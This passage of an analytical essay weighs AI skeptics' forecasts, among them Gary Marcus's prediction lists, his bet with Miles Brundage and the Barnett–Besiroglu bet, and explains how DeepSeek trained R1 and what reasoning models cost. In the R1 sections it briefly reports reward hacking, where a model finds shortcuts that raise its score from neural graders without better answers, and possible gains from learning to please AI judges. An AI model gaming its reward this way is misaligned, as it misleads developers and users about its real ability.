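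Marcus sensibly chose Connections, a puzzle with room for improvement. His chart would have been a good forecast if he had added that no model would pass a certain score before a certain date, but he wrote only that the doubling had "perhaps" come to an end. A person who ran o1-pro, a reasoning model, on the puzzles in 2025 reported that it had improved greatly, so the line did not stay flat. This is evidence against a forecast that AI would stop improving, but it hardly counts against a forecast about pretraining.

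The flat stretch on Marcus's chart is also poor evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI had not said that GPT-4 Turbo used more computing power than GPT-4. Marcus suspected that Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, in which case the small gain would matter a lot. But if OpenAI had just made a cheaper model of about the same scale, the small gain would not show what happens when a model is scaled up.

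### Seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions. About ten months later, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. He later put his score at seven out of seven and asked Oliver Habryka, who had moderated the 2023 timelines discussion between Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo, for a critique.

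Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described 2024. His total came to 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | False as stated, since he counted over 20 from more than 10 companies, but it pointed at something real | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | False, because of reasoning models; OpenAI had published o3's test results by the end of the year | 0 |
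| Price wars | True enough, though the best models still commanded high prices | 1 |
| Very little moat (protection from competitors) | Ambiguous, leaning true; the leading companies had stayed the same for years | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Unambiguously true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | "Extremely false", since few technologies had ever spread faster | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | False, mainly because of Nvidia's profits | 0.1 |

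Habryka thought that a fair grader could get to four and that five would be "seriously stretching things". Marcus replied that the critique was uncharitable and "redolent of motivated reasoning".

Marcus has the stronger argument about profits. "Split 7 to 10 ways" plainly refers to the companies that make the models, and Nvidia sells them chips. He also has a fair complaint about GPT-5. In January 2024, bettors on a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release it before January 2025, so he was disagreeing with most of them. But he had also allowed for a release by adding "or disappointing GPT-5". One reader noted that, if the GPT-5 part is what counts, the grade depends on whether OpenAI chose to call one of its reasoning models GPT-5, which is a strange basis for grading a forecast about technology.

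Marcus said that only about two models existed when he predicted how many there would be, and that his figure had surprised people. Another reader answered that many people in Habryka's circle already expected dozens, based on estimates of how many chips Nvidia would make and how many had been needed for GPT-4. A forecast of "seven or more" would have been right, but Marcus also gave an upper limit, which was too low.

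The dispute over adoption was about the word "lasting". Marcus argued that companies had tried AI but not adopted it. Habryka read "modest lasting adoption" as adoption that would be both modest and lasting, but conceded that Marcus had a better case if he meant that only a modest amount would last. In December 2024, it was too early to tell how much would last.

If Marcus gets full credit for profits and half credit for both GPT-5 and adoption, his score rises to 5.15, which is respectable. But Habryka's method doesn't account for how hard a prediction was. Marcus earned a full point for predicting that nobody would solve hallucinations within ten months, as much as he would have earned for a much less likely prediction that came true.

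Only one of the seven predictions clearly passes the second test. If OpenAI had released Orion in 2024 and it had been as big a leap as GPT-4, the prediction of "no massive advance" would have failed. The predictions about price wars and moats are less closely tied to a slowdown. If every larger run had still brought a large gain, the company with the most chips might have pulled ahead and charged what it liked. But the people who expected dozens of models at GPT-4's level assumed that rivals would buy enough chips to catch up, not that progress would slow.

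In the same review, Marcus wrote that his 2022 prediction that pure scaling would "eventually start to run out" seemed to have come true in November and December 2024. He based this on what industry insiders had said. He also wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round and it then raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion. He said he had overstated his prediction that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment.

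### The lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus organised his list for 2025 better, sorting its 25 predictions into 17 of high confidence, 6 of medium and 2 of low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, he should have expected to get about 16 right, so the label was accurate by his own count.

But his predictions were fairly safe. Only two of the 17 included a number. One was that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and the other was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5%. About half predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States, or reasoning errors. The first prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025, which he contrasted with Elon Musk's guess that AI would be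 smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. Many people who expected AGI by 2030 would have agreed with Marcus about 2025.

Even the vaguer predictions could have been made checkable. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a question titled *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* It resolves to yes if Marcus, or somebody in his role, can find, without hacking tricks, three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Bettors put the chance at 43% in one copy of the page. By contrast, "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI" would be true if a model made one such mistake a month.

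The prediction at the bottom of Marcus's list bears most directly on pretraining. He wrote that there "could continue to be" no GPT-5-level model throughout 2025, meaning one that the AI community judged to be a huge leap across the board. He expected more models like o1, which would be good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. This prediction would have been wrong if pretraining had kept its earlier returns. He gave it low confidence, a few weeks after announcing that diminishing returns were confirmed.

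Marcus's prediction turned out fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and few people thought it was a huge leap over what they already had. But *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, a reply to an opinion piece by Marcus, argued that GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3 and a very large one on the original GPT-4, and that this was on trend. Marcus had not said which model to compare it with. The prediction also isn't among the 17, so the score of 16 doesn't include his best forecast about the slowdown.

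For 2026 he offered "six or seven" predictions:

- AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.
- Humanoid robots for the home would be all demonstration and very little product.
- Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate.
- People would come to see 2025 as the year the AI bubble peaked.
- The backlash against generative AI would grow, and AI would be an issue in the American midterm elections.
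- His own predictions would be less accurate than last time, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

He doubted that many people would publicly disagree with the first. On 6 September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's blog post, quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The reply is fair, but Marcus's own list has no definition either, so the two could still disagree after the deadline.

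The prediction about the bubble can't be proven wrong on any particular day, because Marcus allowed that valuations "may go up before they fall" and left it to be judged in hindsight. None of the predictions depends much on pretraining. The one about new approaches depends on it most, because researchers would probably be less interested in alternatives if training larger models still worked as well as before.

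### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's most precise forecast is a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

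| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most able people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

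An AI that did everything on the first two levels would score six, so for Brundage to win, it would also have to do two of the last four tasks. Forrester complained that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and a reader of the original post told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Seven wouldn't necessarily be evidence against it, since most people with general intelligence never write a book that could win a Pulitzer.

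The odds seem to show that Marcus was unsure of himself, because he risked so little. They don't. Let p be his estimate of the chance that AI will do eight tasks. On average he gains

$20,000 × (1 − p) − $2,000 × p = $20,000 − $22,000 × p

This is positive whenever p is below 20/22, or about 91%. If Marcus thought success had a 10% chance, he would gain $17,800 on average. At 50% he would gain $9,000, and at 90% he would still gain $200. So the bet was attractive to him whether he thought Brundage was almost certainly wrong or probably right. Brundage gains on average only if p is above 91%, so the odds are very informative about his beliefs. Marcus and Brundage later added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and the arithmetic supports that advice.

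Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity. That doesn't change the break-even point for someone who cares only about money going to his own choice of charity, but either man loses less by being wrong.

Other forecasters expected Marcus to win. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows him at 83%, with 54 people forecasting. On related questions, the same people gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it reliably before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form. So a win for Marcus would not surprise even people who expect AI to manage most of the tasks within a couple of years of the deadline.

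The bet also tests the pretraining claim only roughly. More productive pretraining would have helped Brundage's chances, but Marcus could win even if AI progressed very fast for three years and could do seven of the ten tasks. Reasoning training could also win the bet for Brundage even if pretraining stopped improving.

### "Approximately zero"

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". In a comment about GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said more tentatively that no AI had succeeded on any of the tasks "AFAIK", and that it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress.

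He gave no results for the individual tasks. His reason for doubt was that models still make things up, which matters most for the obituaries and legal briefs and less for the video games. AI had apparently made at least some progress on video games, since Astra scored 63% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though those are much smaller than commercial games.

Of the tasks, converting proofs is probably the one that AI is most likely to be able to do already. Mathematicians leave out steps that other mathematicians could fill in. A formal language such as Lean requires every step, and a program then checks them all. Marcus and Brundage clarified this task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI would have to convert all of 20 papers from different areas. The papers would use only theorems that are already in formal libraries or that the AI could trace back to such libraries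 with a limited amount of extra reading. Requiring all 20 is quite strict, because an AI that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row, and it needs a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance.

In October 2026, OpenAI released what Zvi, in *AI #190*, described as solutions to hundreds of maths problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many of them came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. An AI that can write a new proof and then formalise it should be able to formalise many existing ones. But OpenAI could choose which results to formalise, and a model writing its own proof can pick an argument that is easy to put into Lean. Neither choice is available with 20 papers that somebody else has selected.

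Nobody seems to have passed the test as written, and Marcus wrote before this release. But the bet's rule is more generous than his remark suggests. The judges are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks, and not to fail AI just because nobody has tried the task. By that standard the count could already be one or more, but it could also be far short of eight, in which case Marcus would still be on course to win.

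Marcus had tried to bet with Musk too. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made one public offer over the future of AI in June 2022, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Marcus says he later offered a million dollars against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. He says he offered a million again in 2026, when Musk said AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk answered neither of the million-dollar offers. They were serious, but Marcus was betting against one of the most optimistic forecasters in the field, and he would win either bet even if AGI came in 2029.

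### Skeptics who were more specific

Two other skeptics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, lost a similar bet three years before the Brundage bet comes due. They had offered it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in response to a public claim in 2022 that there was at least a 30% chance that dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. They thought this was greatly overstated. Both later discussed timelines with Erdil.

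They listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen by 1 January 2026:

- A model, or a group of models, scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A laboratory uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion, to train one model.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model gets more than 80% of the competition-level problems right on APPS, a programming test.
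- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The stakes were even, so the bet made sense for its proposers only if they thought they had at least a 50% chance of winning. They also offered a version that ran to 1 January 2030, according to Manifold's companion question for 2030. Its odds were 3 to 1 in their favour, so it made sense for them at any chance of winning above 25%. Readers could therefore estimate how confident the proposers were, which isn't possible with Marcus's side of the Brundage bet.

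Two people accepted the bet. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. He wrote that even if he ended up winning, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December, also before the deadline. In February 2025, users of the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning on the bet's literal terms.

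They were unlucky or careless with one of their measures. The best published score on MATH had been 6.9%, but one of them later realised that it came from a version of GPT-2, since nobody had fine-tuned anything larger on the problems, so the real starting point was higher than it looked. Still, their skeptical forecast had a measure, a threshold and a deadline, and its outcome was sensitive to whether scaling kept working. Between 2022 and 2023 it did, and they lost. A reader who revisited the bet three years later reported that the mathematics and benchmark conditions had all been met, but the "two 'real world' components", presumably the dishwashing robot and the Tesla, had not. This is the pattern one would expect from Erdil's argument from Moravec's paradox.

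On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He has graded them in public every January since. He dated most of them "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year. For example, he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, which sets clear dates but leaves room to dispute what counts as generally agreed.

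Brooks's forecasts on robots are easier to judge, and Marcus cites them in his own lists. In September 2026 Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. He gave a measure, a current value and a rate of change, which is more than most people on either side offer. But he could be right about robots whether or not pretraining slowed, because even undiminished returns from pretraining on text might not have produced a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

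Only one of the forecasts here gave a deadline for a plateau. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list Lunt posted on LessWrong in 2025 in reply to *AI 2027*, predicted that language models would be "broadly acknowledged to be plateauing" by the end of 2027, with a wider discussion about what should replace them. Lunt also predicted that AI would not outperform most coders or AI researchers, and that studios would not be using it to make games of 2025 quality in a month.

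Lunt explained the plateau by distinguishing shallow thinking, such as recall and arithmetic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes (96 in GPT-3), which limits how many steps it can take before producing it. Within that limit it can complete "23 + 15 =", but it can't solve a problem that needs hundreds of steps in sequence. Lunt thought that letting a model write out its reasoning helped, but only as a "hack", because most of its working memory disappears between one word and the next.

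This would have been a good basis for forecasting a particular kind of problem, but his forecast was about opinion. "Broadly acknowledged" could come true because of a few disappointing releases and a lot of press coverage, as nearly happened in November 2024 and August 2025, and it could fail even if models really were plateauing. He gave no probabilities and said he was guessing from his experience as a programmer. He also expected AI to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027, so he would apparently have conceded one of the ten tasks to Brundage.

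A numerical forecast for a single date can also be right without showing how fast scores are rising. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that a top score below 60% on ARC-AGI-2 at the start of 2026 would not be surprising. The top score was 54%, so the guess was right, but Google reported 77% a few weeks later.

Some skeptics would rather not forecast at all. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, published in February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer wrote "prove, don't predict" and said he would take extreme claims about AI seriously only once someone could show him the effects. He offered a bet anyway because he thought nobody would otherwise take skepticism seriously. The bet is about AI's effects on the world, which could stay small for three years even if every model met its developer's expectations.

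### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Measure and threshold | Deadline | Probability | Different if pretraining had kept its returns? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022 essay | None | None | None | Partly | Cannot be graded |
| Marcus, April 2024 | MMLU and Connections scores, no threshold | None | None | Unclear, as GPT-4 Turbo may not have been a larger run | Connections scores later rose with reasoning models |
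| Marcus, seven for 2024 | Ranges for two, loose wording for the rest | End of 2024 | None | Clearly for one of the seven | 7 by his count, 3.25 by Habryka's |
| Marcus, 17 high-confidence items for 2025 | Numbers for two | End of 2025 | "High" | Hardly | 16 by his count |
| Marcus, no GPT-5-level model in 2025 | A "huge" leap by consensus | End of 2025 | "Low" | Yes | Roughly right |
| Marcus, list for 2026 | Loose wording | Mostly end of 2026 | None | Hardly | Open |
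| Marcus against Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, with judges | End of 2027 | Above 91% for Brundage, anything lower for Marcus | Slightly | Open |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | At most one of seven events | 1 January 2026 | At least 50% | Yes | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Brooks | Named events | A year for most items | None | Hardly, for robots | Graded every January |
| Lunt | A "broadly acknowledged" plateau | End of 2027 | None | Partly | Open |

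Two of these forecasts clearly pass the second test. Barnett and Besiroglu lost theirs, and Marcus had little confidence in his.

During the argument over Habryka's grades, a reader suggested a better version of Marcus's 2024 prediction. It said that nobody would release a system in 2024 that improved on GPT-4's broad abilities as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3's, with the improvement apparently due to larger pretraining. This version has a comparison, a deadline and a cause. It would have failed if Orion had been the leap OpenAI's staff hoped for, and it would have come true however well reasoning models did.

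The same reader thought the better version of the prediction would have been fairly uncontroversial. People in that circle expected developers to reach about "GPT-4.65" by the end of 2024. If each whole version number represents a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, GPT-4.65 would have about twenty times GPT-4's, well short of what a true GPT-5 would need. A critic who had published the better version would have been right, and so would many of the people who expected AGI within a few years.

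## How the skeptics treated reasoning models

The success of reasoning models was consistent with the prediction that gains from pretraining would shrink, but most critics had claimed more than that. Gary Marcus had doubted that neural networks could reason reliably without symbols, and in November 2024 he thought AI as a whole was stuck, so he had to account for o1, o3 and R1. He said the new models proved him right, and also that their gains were an exception limited to mathematics and code. Others said the gains were real but too expensive to sustain. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, revised his view. How good each answer is depends on how reasoning models work.

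### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero shows the method more clearly because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it any worked examples.

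1. DeepSeek gave the model a question whose answer a computer can check, and had it write 16 attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random.
2. A simple program scored each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in coding it ran the code on test cases. Attempts also earned credit for format, meaning that the working and the answer stood in the right places. Nothing scored the working itself.
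3. The training then made the attempts that had scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
4. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other attempts at the same question:

adjustment = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

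If we ignore format, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could move the model, and penalised it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

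During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers got much longer. Without being given examples to copy, it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both the score and the typical length jumped. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score further, to 86.7%. So the finished model does better when it can use more computing power on a question, both by writing longer answers and by making more attempts.

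R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added writing and other ordinary tasks. It also ran a second round of reinforcement learning, in which other neural networks scored some answers for helpfulness and safety.

The method still depends heavily on pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from it. A model that gets a question right 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while one that gets it right once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance. Reinforcement learning of this kind mostly strengthens what the pretrained model can already do occasionally.

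R1's pretrained model had learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this is why it could produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from. Some of the text came from web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. Developers had used reinforcement learning on chatbots for years, but mainly to make their answers more helpful and less offensive. R1's training was new because the model also learned from whether its answers were correct, instead of only imitating text.

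### Whether R1 is neurosymbolic

In February 2025, Marcus wrote that test-time compute confirmed a central claim of his 2022 essay, that the field would need "new techniques besides pure LLMs". He also declared "Neurosymbolic for the win!", noting that DeepSeek described R1's scoring as a "rule-based reward system".

The first claim is true, but it is a weak forecast, because a prediction that a field will need something new is wrong only if nothing new helps. A few of his opponents talked as if scale were everything, and he was right to disagree with them. But the essay specifically recommended symbol manipulation, so it matters whether R1 does this.

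Scoring answers by rule doesn't make R1 neurosymbolic, at least not in the sense Marcus had in mind in 2022. DeepSeek used the rules only during training, to mark answers. The finished R1 is a neural network with the same design as the pretrained model but different weights, and at release it couldn't use a calculator. Pretraining also relies on a fixed rule, which compares the model's prediction with the text that came next. If scoring by rule were enough, GPT-3 would be neurosymbolic too, and Marcus would have had no reason to criticize it.

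Marcus's own definition is stricter. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which he wrote with Belle, describes an approach that combines neural networks with symbolic *reasoning*. A program that checks whether two numbers match is symbolic, but it does none of R1's reasoning.

In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus credited deep learning with mastering the video games Pong and Breakout. He said that Go and chess had needed some help from symbolic algorithms, because those programs search through possible moves while they play. The networks that mastered Pong and Breakout had learned by reinforcement learning from the score, which the game calculates by fixed rules. So he counted a network trained on rule-based scores as deep learning and called a system a hybrid if the finished program still used symbols, a standard by which R1 is deep learning.

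R1-Zero, a network with no symbolic parts, scored 77.9% on competition mathematics, which fits poorly with Marcus's essay. He had written that deep learning on its own struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic", and that symbols were much better placed to reason through complex scenarios. This result doesn't refute him, since he was comparing symbols with the networks of 2022 and a good score doesn't establish reliability, but it is strange to count it as a win for symbols.

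Marcus could have made the narrower point that DeepSeek's use of rules fits his general view that learned systems are less trustworthy than explicit ones. DeepSeek graded answers with rules because it had found that neural networks were unreliable graders in long training runs. The model being trained finds shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers, a problem called reward hacking, and explicit rules are harder to exploit in this way.

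His case is much better for models that can use tools. In July 2025 he published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which his critics read as claiming that a language model that calls a code interpreter is already neurosymbolic. That seems fair, because when a model writes a short program and a computer runs it, symbols do part of the work of answering the question, and the program handles numbers that never appeared in training. Marcus had claimed this advantage for symbols in 2022. The example also partly supports his old opponents, because engineers supplied the interpreter but the network learned when and how to use it.

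Marcus has stuck to this view. When asked why he saw AI companies' use of "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools, as a failure, he replied that he didn't. He pointed to his newsletter on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM". His praise is consistent with the 2022 essay but hard to reconcile with the progress claim, because a field that has just produced its biggest advance in years is not stuck.

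He has been less consistent about Grok 4. In September 2025, in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.*, he cited it as evidence against scaling, because it had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was "only moderately better". Two months earlier, he had cited it as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. Both could be true if the tools helped a lot and the extra training hardly helped, but then the whole system should have been more than moderately better. Grok 4 is also a poor test of pretraining, because a chart xAI showed at the model's launch suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as pretraining.

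Other critics of scaling reject the neurosymbolic approach that Marcus favors. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and Rich Sutton thinks that adding a symbolic, more handmade element is "probably a mistake". If tool use vindicates anyone, it vindicates only Marcus and others who favor the neurosymbolic approach.

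### Whether the gains stop at mathematics and code

Marcus's other response was that reasoning models are good only at certain things. The day after OpenAI announced o3, he wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that the best results were "truly impressive". But he noticed that almost everything in the demonstration was mathematics, coding or IQ-test-style puzzles. In such fields, developers can create huge numbers of practice problems in advance. He thought the most important question was whether o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems, and he saw no evidence that it would.

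Marcus was right to be cautious about the o3 demonstration. He wrote in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that nobody could know how important the advance was until outside scientists had examined it. OpenAI had not released the model, and it had used 75% of ARC's public training set to train the version that scored so well on the puzzles. When it released a model called o3 the following April, it confirmed that this was a different version.

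The "possible asterisk" is harder to defend. Marcus attached it to his score for 2024, in the *Review of past predictions* that opens his list for 2025, because few outsiders had yet been able to examine o3. But customers could already use o1, which had the same kind of training and was far better at mathematics than the GPT-4 models of the time. So if reasoning models were a possible exception to "no massive advance", that exception began before o3.

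In February he argued more precisely that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each improved on their predecessors across the board, whereas the new systems had improved in "certain domains such as coding and math". The training method gives good reason to expect this. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because the answers can be scored 1 or 0. Guo and colleagues write that dependable scoring is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up their method there remains an open problem.

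They also tested R1 at several stages, which gives a rough measure of how far the gains spread. The first two columns below show the model's results just before and just after its main round of training on questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Before reasoning training | After it | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
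| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (harder general requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

These results support Marcus fairly well. The reasoning training helped a lot with mathematics and very little with following instructions, and it had mixed effects on general requests. The gain on MMLU-Pro is large, but many of its questions involve mathematics or science. The gain on SimpleQA probably reflects recovered recall more than new factual knowledge. R1-Zero had already scored 30.3, but training on examples of readable reasoning had probably disturbed the model's recall, and the later training mostly restored it.

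The last column fits his argument less well. The finished R1 was much better at general requests, so a reasoning model doesn't have to be a specialist. Those gains came mainly from the later training stages, which added ordinary writing tasks and used neural networks as judges. DeepSeek used the judges for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because training with them for longer risked reward hacking. An AI model also grades AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so some of the improvement could reflect learning to score well with AI judges.

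R1 also shows that the boundary depends more on what developers can easily check than on whether a task is mathematics or code. R1 was hardly better than DeepSeek's previous model at repairing real software, because checking such repairs takes a long time and DeepSeek had not yet done much reinforcement learning on them. Developers can work on making more tasks easy to check. By September 2026 the best models had improved greatly at longer software tasks and at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which are neither mathematics nor ordinary coding.

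Even so, a game has a clear winner. Every benchmark needs a way to mark answers, and developers can often use a similar method to train a model. Benchmarks will therefore tend to make reasoning training look more general than it is. There is much less evidence either way about work that nobody knows how to mark reliably, such as career advice. Some skeptics accept that models have improved broadly but credit better data or training on the output of larger models. The companies don't publish enough information to separate these causes.

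Marcus was right that reasoning training works best where a computer can check the result, but wrong if he meant that the gains would stay within the two fields OpenAI chose to show in December 2024. Computers can check much valuable work, and the range of work they can check has been growing.

### What the gains cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, accepted that the gains were real and asked how much computing power they took. In October 2025 he re-examined two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots the model's score on AIME problems against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computing power used to answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from their spacing that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power.

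| Where the computing power went | Effect of 100 times as much | Needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | about 20% to 80% | 100 times as much |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% to 66% | 10,000 times as much |

The second line on the chart is about half as steep, so the same rise takes a 10,000-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one. For a rise from exactly 33% to 66%, the increase would be closer to 4,000-fold than 10,000-fold. But a later chart, which also covered o3, showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, so Ord's estimate is about right for this test.

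This sounds ruinous, and yet the early gains were nearly free, because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose that it added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1. Ten times as much would add 10%, and the whole bill would rise by only about a tenth. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the same step is very different:

(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 times the total cost

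After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the cost by nearly ten. Ord thought Grok 4 had already reached this point and that the other leading companies were close to it. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before such cheap gains ran out.

He also estimated that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to match one step in the GPT series, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is the shakiest part of his analysis, because it combines his reading of the AIME charts with rough estimates of how much extra computation at answering time can replace a larger training run. All of his figures assume that the training method stays the same. If developers find a better one, as they did when they moved from pretraining alone to reasoning models, the old slope no longer helps much in predicting the next model's performance.

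Scores have kept rising in the year since. This doesn't contradict Ord, because he was predicting the gains from more computing power, not AI's overall progress. But anyone who took his charts to mean that capabilities were about to level off has been wrong so far.

The other cost is that of longer answers, which a company pays for each time somebody uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Ord calculated that most of the benefit in the first reasoning models came from letting them write much more, about 30 times as much in one example. Ege Erdil had already included a similar point in his forecast in early 2025, arguing that AI labour would become slower and more expensive as it moved on to harder work.

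o3 was an extreme example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists what it cost to solve the first version of the ARC puzzles, using prices that the organisation has since revised. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at $26 each. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5%, at $4,560 each. A person would do one for about $5. Marcus, working from earlier estimates, struggled to see how the economics could ever make sense.

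High cost is a good argument against expecting AI to replace workers next year, but a much weaker argument that AGI is decades away, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance tends to fall. Chollet thought the price would drop quickly, and told readers to plan for o3's abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

### Chollet's response to o3

Until then, Chollet had been one of the more prominent skeptics. He thought a language model stores millions of small "programs" learned from human writing and applies the one that best fits a prompt. With enough training data, he argued, the model can become highly skilled at almost anything, but it can't put together a new program for a problem unlike any it has seen. He had designed the ARC puzzles to expose this weakness. GPT-3 scored 0% on them, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only 5%, although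 a crude search through possible solutions could get up to 50%.

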